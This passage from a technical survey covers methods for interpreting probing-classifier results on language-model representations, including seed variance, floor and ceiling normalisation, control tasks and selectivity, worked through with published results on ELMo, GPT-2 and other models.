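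Researchers can deal with both problems at once by resampling whole articles and keeping the two probes' answers to each article together.

### The order of ELMo's layers changes with the random seed

Resampling the text does not account for randomness in training the probe. A probe starts from random weights, so a different seed gives a slightly different classifier. Voita and Titov repeated their tagging experiment with five seeds. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%).

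With the same ELMo model and the same 56,684 test tokens, layer 1 was ahead by about 96 tokens with one seed and behind by about 57 with the other. Voita and Titov chose these two seeds to illustrate the reversal, so the swing may be larger than usual, but it is nearly as large as the 0.3-point gap between the tuned probes.

Either difference could be significant in a paired test on one pair of trained probes, but the result would apply only to those two classifiers. To support a claim about the layers, researchers would need to train several probes on each layer with different seeds and check whether the difference in average accuracy is large compared with the variation between seeds. For a random-projection baseline, they should also redraw the random encoder several times.

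### A detectable difference can still be small

A larger test set makes smaller differences detectable. With 4 million independent tokens, the unpaired standard error would be about 0.012 points, so a difference of 0.05 points would be highly significant even though it amounts to only one token in 2,000.

A small overall difference can also conceal a large one on the tokens that matter. The word-identity baseline mistags 10.1% of tokens in Zhang and Bowman's data. If two representations do equally well on all other tokens, then

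$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = 0.101 \times \Delta_{\text{hard}},$$

so one point of overall accuracy is about ten points on the hard tokens. The best language model's lead of 3.2 points over the untrained network would be a lead of about 32 points there. In practice some of the lead may come from easier tokens, so researchers should report accuracy on the hard tokens separately.

Even a perfect comparison of tagging accuracies would measure only what the 45 tags distinguish. Two layers could tag equally well and still differ in what they represent about phrases or about the relation between a verb and its subject.

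### Floor and ceiling as a general method

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) turned this reasoning into a general method for interpreting probe scores. Garg mostly uses $R^2$, the share of a numerical target's variance that a predictor explains. A score of 0 means the predictor does no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect prediction.

Let $T$ be the target, $O$ a restricted set of simple inputs, and $I$ the full input. The floor and the ceiling are the best $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from $O$ and from $I$:

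$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

Here $\text{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that remains in the target for someone who knows $O$. The headroom is $\Delta = \rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$. If a probe on a representation $H$ scores $R_H^2$, its normalised score is its share of the headroom:

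$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs allow, and 1 means it does as well as the full input allows. For tagging, $T$ is the tag, $O$ is the word type, $I$ is the sentence, and accuracy replaces $R^2$. The untrained network's 55% is this score, calculated with the best model's accuracy in place of the highest accuracy the sentence allows.

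If a network computes its vectors from $I$ alone, no probe can exceed the true ceiling, whether or not the network was trained. An untrained network can exceed the floor, as Zhang and Bowman's did. A score above the floor therefore shows that the vectors carry more information than the simple inputs do, but it doesn't show that training added that information.

Garg shows that headroom can vanish in two ways. If the target hardly depends on what the extra input reveals, the floor rises towards the ceiling. If the extra input reveals too little about something the target does depend on, the ceiling falls towards the floor. Both happen in tagging. Context rarely changes the answer because most word types have one dominant tag, and where annotators were inconsistent, the sentence does not determine which tag they chose.

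### A test with a known floor and ceiling

Garg tested the method on simulated meta-analyses, for which the floor and ceiling can be computed exactly. A meta-analysis pools several studies of the same effect. Here, each of 32 studies reports an estimate $x_i$ and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects vary between studies with a hidden variance $\tau^2$. The best pooled estimate weights each study by $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, so a model has to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the estimates scatter.

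Garg trained small transformers, the largest with about 794,000 parameters, to predict the overall effect. The probes then tried to recover the hidden variance $\tau^2$ and the logarithm of the total weight,

$$\log S_1 = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}.$$

The floor is what the sampling variances alone predict, and the ceiling also takes the estimates into account.

Garg next ran the models on data with much noisier studies. Prediction errors grew 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest model, which had not learned the task reliably. Probe scores also fell sharply. The table gives the results for the largest model, averaged over five seeds.

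| Target | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's $R^2$ | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log S_1$ | Original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
| $\log S_1$ | Noisier | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |
| $\tau^2$ | Original | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 84% |
| $\tau^2$ | Noisier | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 85% |

The share of the headroom that the probe recovered did not fall, even though the raw scores fell enough to make the representation look much worse. The ceilings fell by even more than the scores did, because noisy studies contain less information about $\tau^2$. Garg concludes that the information was lost from the data rather than from the representation.

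This conclusion concerns only the information in the vectors. The largest model's own error went from within 3% of an ideal estimator's error to about twice as large. The ideal estimator is given $\tau^2$ and the model isn't, so part of this gap was unavoidable, but the model may also have become worse at using the information it had.

With real data, researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling by training a predictor on the full input. A weak predictor misses patterns, so the estimate is too low and inflates the normalised score. When Garg used linear predictors throughout, the estimated ceiling for $\log S_1$ on the original data was 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82. A linear probe with an $R^2$ of 0.60 then appeared to recover 95% of the headroom, but it recovers about 73% when measured against the exact ceiling.

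### Four claims about language models

Garg also re-examined four published claims that language models represent something about the world. For three of them, Garg set the floor by training predictors on counts of n-grams (short runs of letters or words) in the text, without using a language model. For the fourth, about the board game Othello, Garg used simple summaries of the moves instead of n-gram counts.

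A stronger predictor might extract more from the same text, so these floors may be too low, which would inflate the normalised scores. Garg set the ceiling to a perfect score, which can only lower a positive normalised score. These two choices have opposite effects, so the resulting shares are approximate.

**Geography.** Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the coordinates of places from the vectors that the language model Llama-2 computes for their names. The spelling of the names alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes reached between 0.80 and 0.91, which is 63% to 77% of the headroom above spelling, so the model adds a lot to the spelling. It apparently doesn't add much within New York City, where spelling gave 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37) and the probes scored 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger one.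 The names there often contain boroughs and numbers, which may be enough to explain these scores.

Two of the same study's date-prediction results show that a raw score means little on its own. On the smaller model, the probes for historical figures and for entertainment works both scored 0.79. The floors were 0.60 and 0.16, so the probes recovered 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for entertainment works.

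Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves and probed it for the state of the board. A move can flip the opponent's discs, so working out the board requires more than remembering who played where. Garg's strictest baseline uses which player placed each disc and when, but ignores flips. It predicted 80% of squares correctly, compared with 74% for a linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty.

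That linear probe's score depends on the floor. It recovers 33% of the headroom above a floor that uses only the move number and the position of the square (62%), but its normalised score against the strictest floor is −30%. Garg recommends stating the floor before looking at the probe's scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors of increasing strength. Both steps still require judgement about which information counts as simple.

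The result was much clearer with labels from Nanda and colleagues, who marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99% accuracy and recovered 92% of the headroom above the strictest floor, which is strong evidence that the vectors reflect the flips.

Marks and Tegmark found directions in a model's vectors that separate true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, wording alone predicted truth little better than chance. But on two datasets that compare numbers, it predicted truth with 97% and 99% accuracy, so high probe scores on those two are weak evidence that the directions track truth rather than wording.

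Transfer between datasets is a better test, because wording cues learned on one dataset rarely help on another. A wording-based predictor trained on the number comparisons was at chance (49%) on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 97%. But on the larger model, a probe trained on statements about cities got only 37% of the negated versions of those statements right.

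Chen and colleagues predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's vectors with 94% to 98% accuracy. Predicting the same attributes from the wording of the conversations gave 92% to 98%, and each probe's accuracy was within the margin of error of the corresponding wording score. Language models had written the conversations to reflect these attributes. The scores therefore can't show whether the chat model represents its users.

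With so little headroom, the normalised scores become unstable. For education, the floor was about 97%, and a probe only about a point lower got a normalised score of −24%. Garg therefore compares raw accuracies in these cases. Tagging has somewhat more headroom, but with a floor of 94%, a 0.2-point difference between random seeds would still move the normalised score by about 5 percentage points.

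In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) probed Qwen3-1.7B just before it answered each of 784 factual questions, and compared each probe with the best of four baselines that used only features of the question. The probe for predicting whether the answer would be correct led by 2.4 points. This lead was small but detectable, since it held up across repeated balanced subsamples. The probe for telling refusals from wrong answers led by 7.4 points.

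Kazei also warns that leads of a point or two can come from selection. The probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four, so the expected lead is slightly positive even when the vectors add nothing. Comparing the better of ELMo's two contextual layers with a single random baseline introduces the same bias on a smaller scale.

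## Control tasks and selectivity

Two representations can reach the same tagging accuracy in different ways. For example, a language might have 1,000 equally frequent word types and three equally common tags, and two codes might each turn every word of a text into a symbol. Code A has a separate symbol for every pair of neighbouring words, so each symbol identifies a word and the one before it. Code B has three symbols, one per tag, and a word's symbol matches its correct tag 97% of the time.

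The probe in this example is a lookup table. It stores the most common training label for each symbol and guesses when a symbol is new. With code B, the table has three entries and tags 97% of tokens correctly. With code A, it may need up to a million entries, but with enough labelled text it can do equally well. Suppose a word and its predecessor together always determine the tag, and 95.5% of the pairs in new text also occurred in training. The table tags all of those correctly and guesses a third of the rest correctly, again reaching 97%.

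Suppose instead that each word type gets one of three labels at random and keeps that label wherever it occurs. Code A still identifies every word, so the table learns these arbitrary labels as easily as the tags and again scores about 97%. With code B, each symbol covers hundreds of word types with a random mix of labels, so the table is right only about a third of the time.

Code A carries $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of information about which word it stands for, and code B carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. Subtracting the accuracy on random labels from the tagging accuracy gives about 0 percentage points for code A and 64 for code B.

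Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity, and they call the task with random labels a control task. Code A's selectivity of 0 means that the probe could have learned any other labelling of the words just as well, so the probe's 97% accuracy is no evidence that the code is organised around tags. The code still contains information about tags, since in this example it determines them completely.

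### Building a control task

A control task always belongs to a real task and uses the same set of labels $\mathcal{Y}$. For each word type $v$ in the vocabulary, researchers draw a label $C(v)$ from $\mathcal{Y}$ at random, independently of all the others. The correct answer for a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is then

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \big(C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)\big).$$

Both tokens of "lives" in the earlier example get the same label, whatever words surround them. For tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew the labels in proportion to how often each of the 45 tags occurs in the corpus, so that guessing is about as easy on the control task as on the real one. They don't consider the exact distribution crucial.

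A probe can learn $C(v)$ only from training examples of $v$, because the label of one word reveals nothing about the label of another. This sets a ceiling on control accuracy. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belong to types that occurred in training, and guessing gets a share $c$ of the other tokens right, the ceiling is

$$s + (1 - s)\,c.$$

With $s = 0.97$ and $c = 0.13$, for example, the ceiling would be 97.4%. One of Hewitt and Liang's probes reached 94.1% on the tagging control, so the ceiling in their data can't be much lower than that.

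The random labels in a control task belong to word types, not individual tokens, so a probe that memorises the label for "lives" in training can use it whenever "lives" occurs in the test data. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses a simpler control, which shuffles labels across examples. Its probes, on 13 language models, predict one of three labels describing the state of the evidence for an answer. They reached between 69% and 91% accuracy with real labels and averaged 33.2%, which is chance, with shuffled ones. This is a useful check that no information leaks from the training data into the test data, but it can't show how well a probe memorises. Even a probe with unlimited memory would score at chance on held-out examples, because nothing it memorises about one shuffled label helps with the next.

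Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, each word except the root attaches to a grammatical parent. In "My cat has nine lives", both "cat" and "lives" attach to "has". The probe picks the parent's position, so the number of possible answers depends on sentence length, and a random position fixed for each word type wouldn't exist in sentences that are too short. Instead, Hewitt and Liang assign each word type one of three rules with equal probability: the word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

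### Choosing between probes

Hewitt and Liang first used selectivity to compare different probes on a single representation, ELMo's layer 1. The table gives their tagging results in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points. MLP-2 has two hidden layers instead of one. Dropout here sets a random 40% of a vector's entries to zero during training. The small versions reduce their input to ten numbers. The MLPs do this with ten hidden units, and the linear probe does it by factoring its matrix into two thinner ones.

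| Probe | Tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP-1, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-2, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP-1, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP-2, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear, small | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1, small | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP-2, small | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

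The default MLP-1 probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe at tagging but 21.6 points more accurate at learning arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang infer that its tagging advantage may come from the probe's flexibility rather than from information in ELMo that the linear probe misses. They also conclude that the default probes are needlessly large, since cutting MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to ten lowers tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points.

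Even the linear probe learns arbitrary labels for 71.2% of tokens. This is possible because a linear function of 1,024 numbers can divide roughly a thousand points in general position into any two groups. A fairly small number of common words and punctuation marks also make up much of any English text, so a probe that memorises their labels is right most of the time.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. The small linear probe and the small MLP-1 both have about 10,700 weights, in two matrices of the same sizes. They differ only in that the MLP applies a ReLU between the matrices, yet it scores almost 17 points higher on the control task. On that task it also beats the default linear probe, which has more than four times as many weights.

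Shrinking the hidden layer was the most reliable way to make MLP probes more selective. Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences also made them more selective for tagging, because the probe needs fewer examples to learn the tags than to learn arbitrary labels. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped at some settings, but Hewitt and Liang found no simple rule for choosing its strength. Stopping training early had little effect on selectivity for tagging.

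Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, made both MLPs slightly less selective. Researchers normally use regularisation to stop a classifier from learning quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new text. A memorised word label does carry over, because the word recurs, so a method that improves performance on new text can also improve control accuracy.

The results for dependency edges show why selectivity shouldn't be the only criterion. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores each candidate parent by a weighted product of the two words' vectors.

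| Probe, default settings | Dependency edges | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The running text of Hewitt and Liang's paper gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but their table shows that this figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

MLP-2 is the most accurate probe on the real task by a clear margin, and it still beats the bilinear probe when Hewitt and Liang tune both for selectivity (92.8% against 91.0%). They suggest that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, in which case the most selective probe would miss it. They recommend looking for probes that are both accurate and selective, but accept that an MLP may sometimes be the better choice.

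Selectivity hides this trade-off because it reduces two accuracies to a single difference. In the tagging table, accuracy on the real task varies by only 0.5 points while control accuracy varies by 30, so the selectivity ranking depends almost entirely on how poorly each probe memorises. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes keeping accuracy and complexity separate. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex, and researchers can compare representations by the whole curve of such probes.

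Control accuracy can serve as a rough measure of a probe's complexity. If we rule out any tagging probe when another is at least as accurate and has lower control accuracy, five of the nine remain: all three linear probes, the default MLP-1 and the MLP-1 with dropout. The most accurate MLP scores 0.3 points higher than the default linear probe on tagging and 22 points higher on the control task. Whether the added complexity is worthwhile depends on whether the 0.3-point gain is real, and changing the random seed can produce differences of that size between probes.

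### Control accuracy depends on the representation

Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn, and this is true of the labels, since a network trained before anyone drew them can't have learned which label belongs to which word. But the probe has to recognise a word before it can use the memorised label, and some representations make this easier than others. With the same lookup table as the probe, control accuracy was 97% for one of the two codes and about 33% for the other.

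Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, encountered this problem with GPT-2, a transformer language model. They gave GPT-2 the sentence followed by the word to tag, and read the answer from its prediction of the next symbol instead of training a separate classifier. They kept GPT-2's weights frozen but trained a prefix, a series of 200 artificial word positions placed before the input, to steer the model towards the right answer. They compared this method with an MLP probe and a linear probe, and repeated all three on a GPT-2 with random weights. The figures are again in per cent and percentage points.

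| Network | Method | Tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2 | MLP probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

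On the random network, prompting was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which is right 12.58% of the time. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that prompting learns little by itself and is therefore the most selective method. But by the control task on the trained network, prompting was the least selective. They attributed the conflict to the mistaken assumption that control-task accuracy depends only on the probe. It also depends on the network, since the same MLP probe scored 69.58% on the control task with the trained network and 45.71% with the random one.

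Li and colleagues are right about the assumption, but the result doesn't show that the control task gave a misleading measure of prompting. A trained prefix works through the network's own layers. In a random network, those layers do nothing useful that a prefix could redirect, so failure there is weak evidence that the prefix learns little. In the trained network, the prefix got GPT-2 to produce arbitrary labels for about three quarters of the tokens, which shows a real capacity to memorise, even if much of that capacity comes from the trained layers. Li and colleagues note that the prefix has learned parameters and might learn the task on its own. They suggest that it may fail on random networks because it is so closely entangled with the layers it steers.

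Selectivity is easiest to defend as a property of a probe and a representation together. The Stanford NLP Group's blog post already defines it that way, as the difference in accuracy that a family of probes can achieve on a given representation. When either the probe or the layer is held fixed, differences in selectivity reflect the other, and Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with Proj0 on this basis. A single selectivity score can't be divided into a part due to the probe and a part due to the representation.

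Researchers train the probe twice, once on tags and once on random labels, which produces two classifiers with different weights. Control accuracy therefore doesn't measure the share of tagging accuracy that comes from memorisation. A control accuracy of 92.8% shows that MLP-1 could have reached a high score by recognising words and memorising their labels, but not that the MLP-1 trained on tags did so.

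### Does it matter whether the probe learned the task?

Hewitt and Liang ask whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has merely learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. They regard probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between a tag $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. The average loss $L_T$ of a probe is

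$$L_T = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}_T.$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector. $\text{KL}_T$ is the extra loss that arises because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones, and it is never negative. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the information:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - L_T.$$

A lower probe loss brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and limiting the probe to make it more selective only worsens the estimate.

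Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, use the same equation to defend the distinction. A low loss can come from a high $I(T;R)$, because the representation is informative, from a low $\text{KL}_T$, because the probe has fitted the task well, or from both. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the advice to use the best probe, since a researcher who is estimating mutual information wants a low $\text{KL}_T$.

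Zhu and Rudzicz go further and argue that selectivity, measured with losses instead of accuracies, also estimates $I(T;R)$. Writing $C$ for the control label, the control loss minus the tagging loss is

$$L_C - L_T = \big[H(C \mid R) + \text{KL}_C\big] - \big[H(T \mid R) + \text{KL}_T\big],$$

where $H(C \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the control label that remains once the vector is known. If the control labels are independent of the vectors, $H(C \mid R)$ is a constant. Apart from the KL terms, the difference then rises and falls with $I(T;R)$.

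Hewitt and Liang's control labels don't satisfy that condition. Each label is a fixed function of the word type, so if a vector identifies the word, it also identifies the label, and $H(C \mid R)$ is zero. Independence roughly holds for code B but fails completely for code A. It must also fail for ELMo's layer 1, because MLP-1 predicted the control labels from that layer with 92.8% accuracy.

This undermines selectivity as an estimate of mutual information, but selectivity can still guide the choice of probe. $H(C \mid R)$ and $H(T \mid R)$ are the same for every probe on a given representation, so the difference ranks those probes by $\text{KL}_C - \text{KL}_T$. A probe ranks higher if it fits the tags closely and arbitrary labels badly, as Hewitt and Liang intended.

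Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with a criterion from Pimentel and colleagues, who keep the real labels but replace each contextual vector with one that depends only on the word type. Over more than 10,000 probe configurations on multilingual BERT, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. These correlations are weak, although Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement strong because switching between accuracy and loss within either criterion gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. The choice of probe can therefore depend heavily on both the type of control and whether researchers measure it by accuracy or loss.

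Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks, because giving each word type a single label removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The ideal solution is a table that looks up words seen in training and gives all others the most common label, which is very different from knowing a language. This design is largely deliberate, since a task that rewarded grammatical knowledge couldn't isolate memorisation.

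However, a type-level control measures only the memorisation of single words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on untrained networks memorise configurations of neighbouring words. A control task with a random label for each pair of neighbouring words would come closer to testing for this, although it would need far more training data.

They also object that memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language, so researchers should not penalise a probe for doing it. The reply is that a probing study is meant to measure what the network learned. If the probe memorises from its own training labels that "nine" is a number, that knowledge belongs to the probe, even though it is knowledge of language. But every probe has to learn some connection between vectors and tag names, so the distinction between the probe's knowledge and the network's is a matter of degree.

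The two sides also disagree about how to interpret a less selective probe's errors. MLP-1 tends to tag "Systems" in company names as plural, which Hewitt and Liang saw as a possible sign that it represents ELMo less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues answer that MLP-1 makes fewer errors overall, so a researcher who uses it will be misled less often. Hewitt and Liang's error analysis, based on ten probes of each kind, supports neither side fully. MLP-1 was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", while the linear probe was better at singular proper nouns. Neither overall accuracy nor selectivity shows which of these error patterns better reflects ELMo.

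Pimentel and colleagues do accept one reason to care about simple probes. A contextual representation may make information easier to extract, even though, by their argument, it can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence did. They point out that nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction, and that the number of layers in a probe is too crude a measure of it. Selectivity is also crude, but it does show whether the probe could have learned an arbitrary labelling of the words about as well as the real one.

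### Controls for other shortcuts

Assigning random labels to word types makes sense when researchers worry that a probe will use word identity as a shortcut. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences, where the same input rarely occurs twice. The general approach is to identify a recurring feature that a probe might exploit and assign random labels to its values.

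*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls to test whether position explains its probes' scores. The probes use a language model's internal states at different points in its written reasoning to separate states that "recover" from states that fail. A probe could score well just by identifying where in the reasoning a state comes from. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps every position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other, so position alone can't explain their scores.

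Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, extends the control to a study of benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Braun trains a probe to separate suspect questions from comparable ones the model hasn't seen. If the probe succeeds, the model may represent familiar questions differently, but the two sets may also differ in topic or style.

Braun's control therefore has two parts. The first assigns random labels to individual questions to check for errors in the procedure, such as information leaking between training and test data. The second is the strongest classifier Braun could build from features unrelated to memorisation, such as character sequences, text length and the average of the model's context-free word vectors. On WikiMIA, a dataset that separates older from newer Wikipedia text, this classifier reached about 86% accuracy without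 using the tested model's contextual layers, so a probe's high score there would be weak evidence of memorisation. On two well-matched sets from a different corpus, the classifier stayed near 50%.

Braun found that subtracting the classifier's accuracy from the probe's, much as selectivity subtracts control accuracy, can fail badly. In simulations without any contamination, a test based on the largest difference across layers wrongly detected contamination in 3% of runs when the control used 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. A classifier with more features has more to estimate from the same data, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the difference grew, although the model had not changed.

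Hewitt and Liang's control avoids this problem because it uses the same vectors and the same kind of probe as the real task. But selectivity still depends on the set-up. For example, training the probe on fewer sentences raised selectivity for tagging without any change to ELMo. MLP probes had a selectivity of 24.4 on GPT-2 and 4.5 on ELMo's layer 1, but the two studies used different corpora, tag sets, probes and amounts of training, so this doesn't show that GPT-2 represents parts of speech better.

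Braun's solution is to compare layers with each other. If $a_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, $a_0$ is the control classifier's accuracy, and the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, then the control cancels out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(a_\ell - a_0) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, a_\ell.$$

Surface differences can also be easier to read at some layers than at others, so Braun estimates a baseline for each layer by splitting the unseen questions into two groups, then subtracts it. On models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, one of four comparisons looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. When Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline estimate, the p-value rose to 0.0745 and the result was no longer significant.

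Control accuracy is also an estimate, because it depends on one random assignment of labels to words. A few very common words account for many of the tokens, so a different assignment could shift the result. Researchers who want to interpret small differences in selectivity should repeat the random assignment several times and report how much the scores vary.

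## Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity: the trained and untrained layers compared

Hewitt and Liang trained the linear probe and MLP-1, both with default settings, on vectors from Proj0 and from ELMo's layers 1 and 2. They report tagging accuracy and selectivity, and control accuracy is tagging accuracy minus selectivity. Accuracies are in per cent and selectivity is in percentage points.

| Probe | Representation | Tagging | Control task | Selectivity |
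|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Linear | Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| MLP-1 | Proj0 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| MLP-1 | Layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1 | Layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The tagging accuracies are all within one point of each other, while control accuracy ranges from 65.2% to 95.5%. With both probes, arbitrary labels were easiest to learn from Proj0 and hardest from layer 2. When Voita and Titov reran the control task with the larger MLP-2 probe and scored it on the test data, control accuracy also declined, from 96.3% on layer 0 to 91.9% on layer 1 and 89.4% on layer 2.

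In part-of-speech tagging, layer 2 leads Proj0 by 0.3 points with the linear probe and trails it by 0.1 points with MLP-1. Changing the random seed can produce differences of this size. Hewitt and Liang warn that a reader who looked only at accuracy might think layer 2 encodes nothing about part of speech, because it doesn't beat the random baseline. The gap in selectivity is much larger, at 10.8 points with the linear probe and 7.2 points with MLP-1.

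The Stanford NLP Group's blog post combines results from the two probes. The near-tie in accuracy, 97.1% and 97.0%, comes from MLP-1, while the 10.8-point gap in selectivity comes from the linear probe. The contrast between accuracy and selectivity is slightly less sharp with either probe alone.

### Splitting the selectivity gap

Write $a$ for tagging accuracy, $c$ for control accuracy and $S = a - c$ for selectivity. The selectivity gap between representations $A$ and $B$ is then the accuracy gap minus the control-accuracy gap:

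$$S_A - S_B = (a_A - a_B) - (c_A - c_B).$$

For layer 2 and Proj0 with the linear probe, this gives

$$10.8 = 0.3 - (-10.5).$$

About 97% of the gap comes from the control task. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives the following, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Probe | Selectivity gap | Accuracy gap | Control-accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 minus Proj0 | Linear | 10.8 | 0.3 | −10.5 |
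| Layer 2 minus Proj0 | MLP-1 | 7.2 | −0.1 | −7.3 |
| Layer 1 minus Proj0 | Linear | 5.4 | 0.9 | −4.5 |
| Layer 1 minus Proj0 | MLP-1 | 2.9 | 0.2 | −2.7 |
| Layer 2 minus layer 1 | Linear | 5.4 | −0.6 | −6.0 |
| Layer 2 minus layer 1 | MLP-1 | 4.3 | −0.3 | −4.6 |

With the linear probe, layer 1's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than Proj0's, and layer 2's is 5.4 points higher than layer 1's. Higher tagging accuracy contributes to the first gap, but the second exists despite lower tagging accuracy.

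A selectivity gap can also come mainly from accuracy on the real task. When Li and colleagues compared trained GPT-2 with a random GPT-2, the linear probe's selectivity was 37.7 points higher on the trained network. Its accuracy was 50.7 points higher and its control accuracy 13.0 points higher, so arbitrary labels were easier to learn from the trained network, whereas with ELMo they were harder. One likely reason is that their random GPT-2 had no trained parts, while Proj0 keeps ELMo's trained word vectors. Both studies found higher selectivity in the trained network, but only the GPT-2 study found a large difference in tagging accuracy.

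### From selectivity to encoded information

Hewitt and Liang nevertheless infer from the gap that layer 2 contributes something to tagging that Proj0 doesn't. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe can learn the control task only by recognising word types, so control accuracy shows how easily it can read word identity from a representation.
2. Control accuracy is lower on layer 2 than on Proj0, so a probe on layer 2 can rely less on word identity when it tags.
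3. The probe tags about equally well from both representations.
4. Therefore the probe on layer 2 must make up the difference with something that the trained layers supply.

They write that probes on layer 2 "must rely on emergent properties of the representation". The blog post is a little more cautious, suggesting that layer 2 does encode part-of-speech information.

This account of what language-model training does is plausible, because ELMo's training rewards layer 2 for predicting neighbouring words rather than for preserving the current one, and part of speech should help with those predictions. But other accounts fit the numbers in the table about as well, and each step of the argument has a gap.

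### What low control accuracy measures

High control accuracy is good evidence that a probe can read word identity, but low control accuracy is weaker evidence that it can't, because a probe that can tell the words apart may still be unable to attach an arbitrary label to each of them.

Suppose 1,000 equally frequent word types have vectors spaced evenly along a straight line. Each word's position identifies it perfectly, but with two possible labels, a linear probe can only cut the line at one point and assign one label to each side. If the labels are random, control accuracy will be little more than 50%.

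ELMo's layer 2 shows a milder version of this. The linear probe learned the arbitrary labels of 65.2% of tokens, and MLP-1 learned those of 88.2%. The vectors must contain the information that MLP-1 used to gain the additional 23 points. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that ELMo still gives high-capacity probes "a striking capacity for memorization".

Even 65.2% leaves a lot of word identity available to the linear probe. A rough model is that the probe recognises a share $r$ of tokens and guesses the labels of the rest, getting a share $g$ of those right. Then

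$$c = r + (1-r)\,g, \qquad r = \frac{c-g}{1-g}.$$

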